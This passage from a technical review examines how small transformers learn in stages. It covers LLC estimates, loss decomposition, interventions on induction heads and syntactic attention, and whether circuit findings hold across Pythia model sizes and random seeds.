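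Some behavioural tests showed changes that the LLC did not divide into separate stages. Early in the second stage, the model got better at using the first few pairs but temporarily worse at using later ones. Its outputs for unusual inputs also shrank between steps 1,000 and 4,000, then partly recovered by step 23,000. The researchers expect only large changes to produce separate stages in the LLC, so a list of stages from this method will miss smaller ones.

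The match between stages and changes is also less impressive than it looks in the tables. The researchers drew the boundaries first and then looked for something that changed within each stage. The third and fourth stages of the regression model cover more than half of its 500,000 training steps, and if researchers take enough measurements, at least one will probably change during almost any stretch that long. Repeating the search with randomly placed boundaries would show how many matches to expect by chance.

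### Why learning in stages is unsurprising

The commenter expected almost any test for large changes to find these stages, and gave a simpler explanation for them. Learning several components together is enough to produce a long plateau followed by a rapid improvement.

Two weights are enough to show this. Suppose a model outputs the product $ab$, the right answer is 1, and the loss is $\tfrac12(1-ab)^2$. With very small steps, gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

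$$\frac{da}{dt} = b(1-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a(1-ab)$$

Each weight moves at a speed proportional to the other, so when both are small, neither moves much. If they start out equal, the product $s = ab$ obeys

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = 2s(1-s)$$

The table compares this model, whose product starts at 0.0001, with one that has to learn only a single weight, which starts at the same value.

| Time | Product $s$ | Loss with two weights | Loss with one weight |
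|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.0007 | 0.499 | 0.068 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.462 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.297 | 0.000 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.049 | 0.000 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The product $s$ takes 4.6 time units to rise from 0.0001 to one half, but only 2.2 to go from 10% to 90%. During the plateau, $\ln s$ rises at an almost constant rate, without any abrupt change, which makes it a progress measure. With three equal weights whose product also starts at 0.0001, reaching one half takes about 21 units.

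An attention head multiplies query, key, value and output weights together, and the induction circuit needs two heads that fit each other. We should therefore expect S-shaped learning curves in small transformers even without singular learning theory. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) gives a similar account of how heads specialise. In its experiments, all the heads first attend to the positions that matter most for prediction, then different heads take on different patterns. A simplified model of nearly identical heads, in which each head's learning depends on the others, goes through the same two phases.

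When researchers know how the data were generated, the loss curve can be enough to identify the stages. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) studies transformers trained on sentences from an artificial grammar. Early in training, their loss is close to the value calculated for a model that predicts the last symbol from only the one or two before it. Later stages in the loss curve correspond to learning the grammar's rules at successive depths. Ordinary text has no known formula from which to calculate such losses.

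### When the LLC falls and the loss does not

The two-weight example explains why the loss drops suddenly when a model acquires something new. It explains less about periods when the loss barely changes and the LLC falls, and Murfet based his reply on these periods. In 2023, he had predicted them from the free energy formula, since a lower LLC at the same loss also lowers the free energy. He then pointed to one such period in the language model and two in the regression model.

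Murfet accepted that some other quantity, such as the size of the normalisation weights, might change at the same time. But there are thousands of quantities to track, and he saw no reason anyone would connect that one with a change in the model's computation without first knowing about the LLC.

The revised paper only partly supports this. It describes the regression model's boundaries at 1,000 and 40,000 steps as clearly visible in the loss, so the loss shows where the first period of falling LLC begins. The boundaries at 126,000 and 320,000 steps are better candidates for changes the loss would miss.

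Hoogland and colleagues also compared the LLC with two measures based on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the loss. If the loss grows as $w^4$ along a weight, its curvature at the minimum is zero, just as it is for a weight that does nothing, but the LLC distinguishes the two cases. In the regression model, the Hessian measures revealed only one of the four stage boundaries. They started falling around step 20,000, while the LLC was still rising, and rose again from about step 120,000. This shows that the LLC contains information that these two common measures lack, but the commenter's claim was about every kind of test.

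Behavioural testing can detect the increased fragility on large inputs. It requires only sequences with larger values of $x$, and anyone who cared about robustness might have tested these at every checkpoint. The LLC gave researchers a reason to look closely at a period when ordinary performance was improving.

Researchers can also look for unnamed changes using only a model's outputs. *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, the earlier version of the study, recorded the models' outputs on a fixed set of inputs at each checkpoint, reduced them to a few main directions of variation, and looked for sharp turns in the resulting path. In the language model, one turn appeared to correspond to learning that the next token should start with a space, and another to the induction circuit. Random drift can produce similar turns, so the researchers counted only those that appeared in the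 same place in several projections. The revised paper omits this analysis, although comparing the LLC with it would be fairer than comparing the LLC with a list of named tests.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers have matched changes in the LLC to known events only after training was over, and that nobody has yet used it to predict a transition. The LLC can still help researchers choose which checkpoints to examine.

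Murfet also defended the experiments as a way to validate singular learning theory, but *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* disputes that they do this. The essay argues that the theory's formula is guaranteed to hold only with an enormous number of examples, possibly exponential in the number of weights, and that it depends on features of the loss that any small imperfection would remove. For example, a loss of $w^4$ has an LLC of 1/4, but adding $0.000001w^2$ raises the exact value to 1/2. An estimate based on losses far above $10^{-12}$ would still be close to 1/4, because the extra term matters only very near the minimum.

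The essay gives modular addition as an example of singular learning theory failing. When a network learns it with a squared-error loss, a different theory predicts the free energy correctly. Singular learning theory would require this free energy to come from a region around a single special point, but it does not. Even so, the essay describes LLC estimates as useful measurements that can track how complex a solution a network has learned. The criticism therefore doesn't cast doubt on the stages found by Hoogland and colleagues, but it weakens the argument that finding them confirms singular learning theory.

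### Measuring one head at a time

An LLC for a whole model adds up many changes, so a rise in one part can hide a fall in another. The commenter raised a related concern, that transitions might be happening everywhere all the time, and Murfet pointed to work on restricted LLCs in response. Wang and colleagues let the sampler vary only the weights of one head, which gives what they call a weight-refined LLC. They can also measure the loss on a different set of texts, such as computer code, which gives a data-refined LLC.

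They applied both to the same kind of two-layer language model. The heads' curves started out similar and gradually diverged. An algorithm grouped the curves by shape, and the groups matched the types of heads that the researchers had identified separately from their attention patterns and effects: heads that attend to the previous token, heads that attend to the current token, induction heads, and heads that memorise common token sequences, possibly with gaps. In the second layer, heads with a higher weight-refined LLC had memorised more sequences, while heads with simple rules, such as induction or matching brackets, had lower values.

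This is good evidence that the measure reflects what the heads do, although the attention patterns had already distinguished most of the types. Comparing the two induction heads revealed something new. Their final values were nearly identical on general text, but one was significantly higher on code. Wang and colleagues inferred that this head specialised in patterns common in code. To check, they disabled each head in turn and examined the predictions that worsened most. For this head, those predictions involved more punctuation and special characters. Disabling heads is simpler than estimating an LLC, and comparing the effects on code and prose might have revealed the same difference.

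Wang and colleagues also offer a possible explanation for the fall in the language model's overall LLC during the third stage. They estimated the LLC for different heads on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which contains only the simpler patterns that such a model can learn. During the third stage, these estimates began to fall for the sequence-memorising heads in the first layer and rose for the second-layer heads. The researchers interpret this as the first-layer heads no longer storing some simple sequences and instead combining with the second layer to handle more complicated ones. They call this combination a new circuit and support their account with other interpretability techniques. The measurements do not establish that this change causes the overall LLC to fall.

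The weight-refined version still doesn't require naming an ability, but the data-refined version requires choosing texts, and choosing code or simple sequences reflects some idea of what the model might be learning. This makes it similar to a behavioural test on a chosen dataset, except that it also shows which part of the network is involved.

### Grouping examples by how their loss changes

Another approach is to look for groups of examples that improve at the same time. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, point out that many sudden improvements at different times can average out to a smooth curve. Even the loss on one example may combine several such improvements. Predicting a digit in a sum, for instance, may require both adding the right pair of digits and carrying a 1.

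Their method, POLCA, splits each change in an example's loss according to the direction in which the weights moved. For an example $x$ and weights $\theta_t$ at step $t$, the main part of the formula is

$$L(x;\theta_{t+1}) - L(x;\theta_t) \approx \sum_b \langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

Each $b$ is one direction in the space of weights. The first factor measures how the loss on this example responds to movement in that direction, and the second measures how far the weights moved in it. If movement in one direction lowers the loss by 0.3 while movement in another raises it by 0.3, the ordinary loss does not change. Kangaslahti and colleagues choose the directions in which the loss curves most sharply and add a correction for the curvature. They then track the total change in each example's loss along each direction and group examples whose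 changes follow a similar pattern.

They tested this on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. They also grouped examples by their ordinary loss curves, which is a purely behavioural method and therefore the right comparison:

| Quantity used for grouping | Highest share of carrying examples in any group | Groups with a "hidden breakthrough" |
|---|---|---|
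| Ordinary loss | 51% | 0% |
| Change in ordinary loss | 52% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual weight | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA | 97% | 36% |

Ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the examples that involved carrying, while POLCA separated both. The comparison is somewhat biased towards POLCA, which produces a new set of groups for every direction and so has more chances of finding one made up almost entirely of carrying examples. However, a group with 90% carrying examples already appeared along the second direction, so the extra chances probably don't explain the whole difference.

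The last column is weaker evidence. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the point where a curve's slope changes most, and count it as hidden if that point comes on average after step 1,000, when the overall loss is flat. Even a curve that improves smoothly has such a point, so meeting this definition does not by itself show that anything sudden happened.

A suitable test would have shown the change in the regression model's fragility, whereas the ordinary loss curves for examples with and without carrying were not clearly distinct, even to someone who knew to compare them. POLCA therefore found something that the loss on those examples did not show. But if the model's predictions on carrying examples improved smoothly, the sudden drop along one direction describes how the weights changed, and doesn't mean that the model suddenly became able to carry.

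The researchers repeated the procedure on a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They started with 30 directions and discarded four along which average loss rose. Of the remaining 26 directions, 22 had at least one group that a simple grammatical label could describe. One group consisted of places where the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along one direction, loss fell on noun phrases that rename the noun before them but rose on similar phrases in lists. This result is less certain than the one for addition because the researchers chose the final labels by hand after reading examples, and ordinary text has no known list of skills to check them against.

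POLCA also needs very frequent checkpoints. In the addition experiment, the researchers measured the loss every 20 steps, which they note may be infeasible for larger models. They add that finding the sharply curved directions would also take a lot of computation, but they expect directions that take less computation to find to work nearly as well.

### Tracking components of the activations

Researchers can also break a model's activations into components at each checkpoint and see which ones the model uses, instead of examining the loss. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, did this for seven language models, most of them larger than the transformers discussed here. For each model, they examined six layers at eight checkpoints, using four standard methods to find the components.

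For each layer and checkpoint, the researchers searched for a small set of components, not necessarily ones a person could name, that would preserve the model's predictions. They then replaced the layer's activations with a version built from that set, ran the rest of the model as usual, and measured the effect on texts they had not used in the search.

Four of the models predict the next token and three fill in hidden ones. Keeping about 7% of the available component strength lowered accuracy on these predictions by a median of 0.8 percentage points. When the researchers chose components to reproduce the activations instead, they had to keep 73%. The smaller sets reproduced the activations with almost as much error as replacing every activation with its average. A faithful description of the activations can therefore consist largely of material that the model hardly needs for its predictions.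 No behavioural check could show this, because it concerns what happens inside the model while the output stays nearly the same.

The figures depend on how heavily the search penalises extra components. Bernas and colleagues used one fixed penalty throughout, and smaller sets of components usually changed the predictions slightly more than larger ones. A change in the size of the set during training may therefore partly reflect how well that penalty suits each checkpoint.

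Following an individual component through training is harder, because each checkpoint has its own set and a component at one checkpoint has no automatic counterpart at the next. Crosscoders avoid this problem by learning a single set of components for several checkpoints together. Bernas and colleagues instead trained a mapping from the components of each earlier checkpoint to those of the final one. Rebuilding the final model's activations from earlier components lowered accuracy by a median of 2.7 percentage points. The loss is small partly because of the mapping, which they trained using the final model.

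## Changing the training run to find out why an ability appears

The LLC, POLCA and the tracking of components can show when things changed in an ordinary training run, but they can't establish why. In the small language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, the induction circuit and in-context learning both appeared between steps 8,500 and 17,000. The circuit may have produced the ability, or both may have depended on something else, such as second-layer heads learning to use the output of first-layer heads. The circuit and the ability could even be unrelated, since this window covers half of the training up to step 17,000.

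If two changes appear together during training, repeating the run with other seeds would reveal whether the timing was a coincidence. It wouldn't show whether one change depends on the other, because two changes with a common cause will also appear together every time. Altering one part of training can show this. Baherwani and colleagues found that timing varies a lot between seeds, so each version needs several runs.

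### Making the induction circuit easier to form

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers of different sizes through training. In models with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means that the typical probability of the right token was about 1.5 times as high at the later position. Induction heads, the later heads of the induction circuit, formed during the same period. One-layer models, which can't build the circuit, showed neither change.

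The researchers pointed out that a common cause could explain this. Models might learn at that moment to combine layers in general, which would make induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms. They therefore changed the architecture so that a single layer was enough. In the modified models, each head's key at position $j$ is a mixture of two ordinary keys:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

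Here $\alpha$ is a number that the head learns, and $\sigma$ turns it into a share between 0 and 1. A head can now attend directly to a position that follows an earlier copy of the current token, without relying on a previous layer. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than they did without it.

Testing ordinary checkpoints would have shown equally well when the improvement happened, but not that difficulty accessing the previous token was limiting it. The one-layer result is also evidence against the researchers' suggested common cause, the ability to combine layers, because a one-layer model has no layers to combine. It is weaker evidence about induction heads in particular, since the new keys also make other uses of the previous token easier.

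Olsson and colleagues got their strongest evidence by removing heads from trained models. In small models made only of attention layers, induction heads produced almost all in-context learning, and the researchers rate the evidence for this as strong and causal. For small models that also have MLPs (layers that process each position separately), they rate the evidence that induction heads supply most of the ability as causal but only medium in strength. They did not remove heads from their large models, where the evidence is mainly correlational, and they consider the change of architecture weak evidence at that size.

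### Removing the reward for copying

Loss on ordinary text is a broad measure of in-context learning, and it can mostly reflect copying. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the induction circuit also matters for tasks whose answer is not in the prompt, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". The study trained models with 1 billion parameters, which is larger than what this report counts as small.

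In one experiment, a modified model read the same texts as an ordinary one, but its loss left out every token that it could have predicted by finding an earlier matching pair of tokens and copying. This excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model continued repeated random sequences correctly 93.7% of the time, while the modified model did so 13.3% of the time. A control model whose loss left out the same number of tokens at random scored 93.5%, so the drop did not come from having fewer tokens to learn from.

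The modified model still learned the other tasks, at about the same time as the ordinary one. By the end of training, it averaged 19.5% on 34 of them, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the researchers chose examples that never contained the right answer, the modified model scored higher, 22.1% against 15.1%. The ordinary model may have lost points by copying wrong answers from the examples, so the modified model wasn't necessarily better at the tasks themselves.

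Şahin and colleagues also recomputed the loss-based measure on tokens that copying could not predict, and the ordinary model's sudden improvement disappeared. The jump that Olsson and colleagues recorded therefore seems to reflect mostly copying, while in-context learning in the wider sense can develop without it. However, the modified model still had some weak induction heads, and the main results come from one seed for each kind of training.

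### Suppressing and encouraging syntactic attention

Removing heads from a finished model, as Olsson and colleagues did, shows which heads that model uses, but those heads may not have been necessary during training. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop, gives an example in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*. Networks that classify images often develop neurons that respond to only one class, such as cats. Networks performed better when researchers kept these neurons from developing during training, even though the neurons look essential.

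*Sudden Drops in the Loss*, also co-written by Saphra, applies the same reasoning to grammar in BERT. The model's loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. At the start of the fall, some heads began to attend mainly to a word's grammatical neighbours, such as the object of a verb. Soon afterwards, the model got much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. This order suggests that the syntactic attention caused the improvement, but among models trained from different seeds, those with more of this attention were not better at grammar.

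The researchers tested the link by adding a term to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

The first part is the usual loss for filling in missing words. The sum runs over pairs of grammatically connected words, and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight between the two words in a pair. A positive $\lambda$ penalises syntactic attention and a negative one rewards it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. The last column is an average over general language tasks after fine-tuning.

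| Syntactic attention | Loss on missing words | Grammar accuracy | Other language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 74% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 59% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 69% |
| Suppressed until step 3,000 | 1.75 | 75% | 74% |

Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training prevented the sudden improvement in grammar. The researchers conclude that this attention is necessary for handling complex grammar, but that claim is too strong for grammar as a whole. The suppressed models kept about 70% of the ordinary models' advantage over the 50% expected from guessing, and the researchers say that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of these abilities. The penalty also discourages attention to a word's neighbours even where they are useful for reasons other than grammar.

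Encouraging syntactic attention helped early in training, but later left the models with a much higher loss and no gain in grammar. The researchers argue that syntactic attention competes with another strategy, which uses the context more diffusely. When they suppressed syntactic attention, the loss dropped suddenly at around step 6,000, well before it usually does.

That led them to try suppressing syntactic attention only briefly. When they lifted the penalty at step 3,000, it emerged sooner and became stronger than in ordinary training. With much longer suppression, it never rose sharply. Lifting the penalty around step 6,000, in the middle of the other transition, produced the worst models. The benefit of brief suppression is small, though. The researchers picked step 3,000 because it gave the lowest test loss, and the advantage was no longer significant with longer training.

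Nobody could have learned this from the ordinary run, where syntactic attention always appears before grammatical ability. The effects on loss and grammar are visible in the outputs, but choosing what to penalise required knowing about the attention heads.

### Supplying parts of the circuit

A penalty on attention affects the whole network. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) intervened more precisely. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences with two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third character of the same class as one of the first two, whose label the network had to give. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so memorising them did not help. The network soon learned to pick one of the two labels shown, which is right half the time, and did no better for a long while. Then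 the loss dropped steeply as induction heads formed.

The researchers used a method they call clamping, in which they hold chosen activations at the values a working circuit would produce, from the first training step to the last, and let the network learn the rest. They applied it to a network with a single active head in the second layer:

| Supplied from the start | What the loss did |
|---|---|
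| Nothing | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| First-layer attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| Everything the first layer does | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
| The first layer and the copying | Nearly smooth decline |
| Everything except the copying | Smooth decline |

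The model that outputs the product of two weights behaves the same way: its plateau disappears if one weight starts at its final value. Singh and colleagues used this reasoning to identify three parts that must develop together: the first layer passing on the previous token, the second-layer head matching the current character to an earlier one, and the same head copying the label it finds. Earlier researchers had concentrated on the first two and assumed that copying was easy.

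The first-layer attention pattern did little by itself. By contrast, the attention bias that Baherwani and colleagues supplied from the start of training removed nearly all of the difficulty in their task, but their pattern already pointed to the inputs needed for the answer.

Singh and colleagues then made the data more varied by adding either classes of characters or labels. Both changes delayed the drop in loss, and the ordinary loss curves look alike. Clamping showed that extra classes slowed only the matching, while extra labels slowed only the copying. Checkpoint tests on the ordinary runs would have shown two similar delays, but not that different parts of the circuit caused them. Singh and colleagues say the explanation makes intuitive sense, and a sceptic might have guessed it from the task, but the clamping experiment provided confirmation that a guess could not.

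Researchers can also test whether the rest of the network helps the circuit form. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a small transformer's training with 19 quantities, three of which together make up an induction head. When the researchers allowed only those three to change, the head formed in much the same way, but slightly sooner.

### Why in-context learning appears and then fades

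A lower loss from memorising can explain why in-context learning sometimes fades, but not why it appears. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, using the handwritten characters with a permanent label for each of 12,800 classes. A network could now either copy the label from an example in its context or memorise the character's label.

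In behavioural tests on sequences with the two labels swapped, the network at first followed the swapped examples, but later in training it relied on its memory instead. Yet when the right label was missing from the sequence, it did barely better than guessing. It had ended up with a mixed strategy, recalling the label from its weights and then looking for that label in the context.

Inside the networks, the researchers found that the two strategies shared most of their second layer. The main change was in the first layer, where heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. To check this, the researchers put the second layer from the end of training into earlier checkpoints. Checkpoints from after the initial plateau behaved as they had before the swap.

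The sharing also explains why in-context learning appears. When the researchers trained a network on data where only in-context learning could work, it got stuck on a long plateau, even though the same ability had emerged quickly when the network could also use memory. With a finished second layer from an ordinary run, the network no longer got stuck. That second layer might have kept traces of earlier in-context learning, so they repeated the experiment with second layers from a network trained only on the mixed strategy. Layers saved after about 10 to 32 million sequences worked, but earlier and later ones did not. As the slower, mixed strategy developed, the second layer became usable for in-context learning and then too specialised for it.

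The experiments show that the strategy that eventually prevailed first helped the one it replaced. From checkpoint scores alone, the two strategies seem only to compete, because one rises as the other falls.

Singh and colleagues put these relations into a small mathematical model with shared and competing components. The model implied that in-context learning would last if it could reach as low a loss as the mixed strategy. In the original data, in-context learning was at a disadvantage because the example in the context was a different drawing of the character from the one the network had to label. When they made the two drawings identical, in-context learning persisted in both the small network and a 12-layer one. The mathematical model predicted the direction of this change before the experiment, but not its timing.

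### What changing the data can show from outside

Much of this requires no access to the network's internals. Someone could have found that in-context learning persists with identical drawings, and most of what Şahin and colleagues found, by changing the data and testing the outputs. The sceptic can fairly reply that an experiment establishes a cause because the researcher controlled what changed, however they measure the effect.

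The study by Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, is a good example. They mostly worked with two-layer models of 50 million parameters and varied the number of texts per training step, $B$, and the number of tokens per text, $C$. The number of steps before induction heads began to form was roughly

$$U = \frac{574{,}000}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

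With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens per step, this comes to about 2,800 steps. Doubling the number of texts per step cuts the steps by 23% but raises the total tokens by 55%. Model size made no significant difference. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, but the comparison appears to include the runs used to determine the formula rather than only new ones.

They also generated text in which they controlled how often a token was repeated and how reliably the same token followed it. When the same token followed only 10% of the time, induction heads never formed, however often the first token was repeated. For induction heads to form, the repetition must therefore be reliable enough for copying to improve the model's predictions.

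Aoyama and colleagues mainly tracked attention patterns, but they also recorded how highly the model ranked the right token in a repeated sequence. In the example run they show, this ranking changed at about the same time as the attention patterns, and accuracy changed slightly later. A researcher using only a good behavioural test would have reached nearly the same formula.

Internal measures are more useful for deciding which data to change. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimates how much each training sample contributes to an induction head. The head forms suddenly, but the timing seems to depend on steady accumulation rather than on particular texts triggering it. Influential samples were spread evenly over training, and samples from other periods worked when the researchers moved them into the window where the head formed. The head kept developing even when they masked 95% of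 the samples in that window.

*What Should Data Teach?* (2026) uses such scores to select training text. Choosing examples by their effect on a circuit as it formed improved the model's recall more than choosing them by their effect on the finished circuit. Neither ranking of the examples could be obtained from the model's outputs alone.

### Whether ordinary training takes the same route

An intervention can also make a model learn an ability in a way it normally wouldn't. The one-layer models with mixed keys are an obvious case, because an ordinary one-layer transformer can't form induction heads that way. In BERT, suppressing syntactic attention made another strategy appear earlier, so the missing attention was not the only difference between the suppressed models and ordinary ones.

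Singh and colleagues (2024) trained their network eight times from the same starting weights, leaving a different second-layer head active each time and switching off the others. Every head could learn the task alone, and the fastest was also the first to emerge in the full network. But the head that emerged second was the third slowest alone, so the presence of the first head may have sped it up. Combining results from parts trained alone is therefore not enough to explain normal training.

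One partial check is to fit a rule to some training runs and use it to predict other, unmodified runs. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) uses an internal precursor to predict when an ability appears. After fitting one constant to five Pythia models, it predicts the timing in six more, five of them trained on a deduplicated version of the data. All six predictions fell within the preregistered margin of 25%, with a median error of 5%. In a separate comparison, the precursor had an error of 8.7%, against 42.5% for heads chosen at random. These results are good evidence that the precursor is informative, but they don't show that it causes the ability.

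*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* first proposed that an ability appears a fixed interval after an internal signal. This rule passed blind tests on two unseen training configurations, with 10 out of 10 and 9 out of 10 abilities arriving within the predicted range. But the interval changed when the researchers varied the optimisation settings. Across 80 runs, the ratio between the two times was stable instead. The signal came 84.3% of the way to the ability, so a signal at step 8,430 implies an ability at about step 10,000. A rule based on this ratio passed a third blind test, with five out of five. It still needs a signal from inside the run, so it can't be used to predict, before training starts, how far a planned change to the data or the attention will move the ability.

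## Whether small-model findings hold at larger scale, and what they are used for

The forecasting rule in *The Kinetics of Training* held for six Pythia models that were not used to fit it, but all six belong to one family. The commenter's second, broader claim was that knowing what a small transformer is good at does not seem very useful. Whether it is useful depends on what carries over to a larger model. This could be when an ability emerges, the order in which abilities emerge, the mechanism behind an ability, or the ranking of training choices, such as which of two datasets gives the better model. Each of these could carry over without the others.

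Liu and colleagues provide the best evidence that the order in which abilities emerge holds at larger scale. They found a similar order in models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. But two models could learn abilities in the same order even if one took ten times as long or did the tasks in a different way.

### Four tasks across the Pythia models

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, examined both timing and mechanism. They tested Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters at checkpoints covering 300 billion tokens of training. They chose four tasks that even small models can learn:

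| Task | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | Mary, not John |
| Pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | he, not she |
| Later year | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | 33 or higher |
| Verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | are, not is |

They scored the models by how much higher the logit or probability of the right answer was than that of the wrong one, so a pass/fail threshold cannot have caused any sudden jumps.

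All the models except the smallest ended training at about the same level on each task. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn faster. On the indirect object task, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the two largest had learning curves more like the 160-million-parameter model's. Tigges and colleagues found this surprising because other studies had reported that larger models learn some tasks faster.

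The attention heads behind these abilities also appeared at similar times. Induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens in most models, and the heads that copy the right name appeared between 2 and 8 billion. This agreement is only rough, since one model could take three times as long as another and still count as similar. Each Pythia training step uses 2.1 million tokens, and the checkpoints at this stage are 1,000 steps apart, so only three fall between 2 and 8 billion tokens.

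The formula that Aoyama and colleagues found for induction heads implies this agreement, because it depends on batch size and text length, which Pythia's developers kept the same for every model. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn skills in order of how often the training data require them, which would also explain the agreement, since all Pythia models learn from the same data. If either explanation is right, an ability should appear at roughly the same point in training in a small model and in a larger one trained the same way. Anyone who changes the data or the batch size would have to measure that point again.

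### Different heads, a similar algorithm

To compare mechanisms, the researchers looked for the circuit behind each task. A circuit here is the smallest set of connections they could find that preserves at least 80% of the model's performance when they replace the activations on all other connections with those from a prompt with a different answer. They searched only models with up to 2.8 billion parameters because the search took too much computation for the two largest.

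The heads that made up a circuit changed during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Another head helped with the later-year task by finding the next item in a sequence, but stopped doing so towards the end of training, just as a head in the last layer took over. The model's performance stayed steady throughout. So a head identified at one checkpoint may not do the same job at a later one.

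The algorithm was more stable than the heads. On the indirect object task, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. A second group passes this on, which steers later heads away from "John". Those later heads then copy "Mary" to the output, helped by others that lower the probability of "John". The researchers worked this out for the finished 160-million-parameter model, then measured how much each step mattered at other checkpoints and in three larger models:

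$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{effect of removing the heads in this step}}{\text{effect of removing every head that could feed the next step}}$$

Once the circuit had formed, these shares did not shift dramatically. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer.

The broad description therefore also holds for a model about 17 times as large. But a share just above 50% means that nearly half the effect could come from heads outside the description. The larger models also detected repeated names with a type of head that the 160-million-parameter model did not use. Circuits tended to have more components in larger models, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task.

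These results are encouraging for research on mechanisms in small models, but Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can do and whose circuits other researchers had already found. They think it very possible that harder tasks, which allow more kinds of solution, would show different trends. Small models probably never acquire many of the abilities that matter for safety, so researchers can't use them to study the mechanisms behind those abilities.

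Internal measures may not transfer to larger models as well as this mechanism did. The early collapse in Billa's measure of representation geometry also occurred at 2.8 billion parameters, but in a model that size it gave no advance warning of changes in performance on seven ordinary benchmarks.

### One small run can mislead

Comparing a single run at each size ignores differences between seeds. In the ten-seed Pythia experiments, models of the same size learned to copy at very different times, and some of the smaller models never learned to. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* shows how such differences can make an ability seem to need a particular model size.

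In the main experiment, the researchers trained transformers on addition problems with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit problems, using 200 seeds at each model size. With fewer than three layers, or only one attention head per layer, no run did well. Just above that minimum, some runs succeeded and others failed, with few in between. As the models grew further, the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy rose gradually. The most common result, however, switched from failure to success at one size, so someone who trained only one model per size would probably have seen a sudden jump.

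Suppose the chance of success rises steadily over five sizes, and a researcher trains one model of each:

| Size | Chance that a run succeeds | Chance that this is the first size to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 30% | 27% |
| 3 | 50% | 32% |
| 4 | 70% | 22% |
| 5 | 90% | 9% |

Two researchers following this procedure could easily disagree about which size the ability requires. Both would probably miss that the smallest model can already learn it. They would need 29 runs at the smallest size to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

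The same reasoning applies to timing, because a successful run gives only one emergence point from a range that may be wide, and a failed run gives none. The addition experiment measured finished models, so it shows how often runs succeed but not how much their emergence points vary. The evidence on that variation comes from the Pythia models trained with different seeds.

The researchers found similar clusters in a larger language model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. Training many such models from scratch would have cost too much, so they reset the last attention layer and the output weights to random values 80 times and continued training each version on news text mixed with questions from the MMLU exam. With 10% exam questions, some versions scored close to zero and others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. With the same mixture, every version of the 1.5-billion-parameter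 model scored around 25% or higher. The versions near zero had failed to learn the multiple-choice format, so the experiment mostly measures whether a model learns how to answer. Resetting only part of the network may also give a different spread of scores than training from scratch with new seeds.

An experiment on English grammar gives a different reason for caution. The training examples fitted two rules for turning a statement into a question, so researchers could only tell which rule a model had learned by testing it on new sentences. Most three-layer models scored around 70% on these sentences, so they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored zero because they consistently applied the wrong rule. Studying only the three-layer models would not have revealed that larger ones split into these two groups.

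Some findings vary less. The training losses of the 80 language models in this study were distributed in a single smooth peak, and the first four stages that Hoogland and colleagues found in their small language model appeared in all five seeds. The clusters appear mainly in abilities that the training data do not fully determine, such as adding numbers longer than any in training.

### Choosing training data with small models

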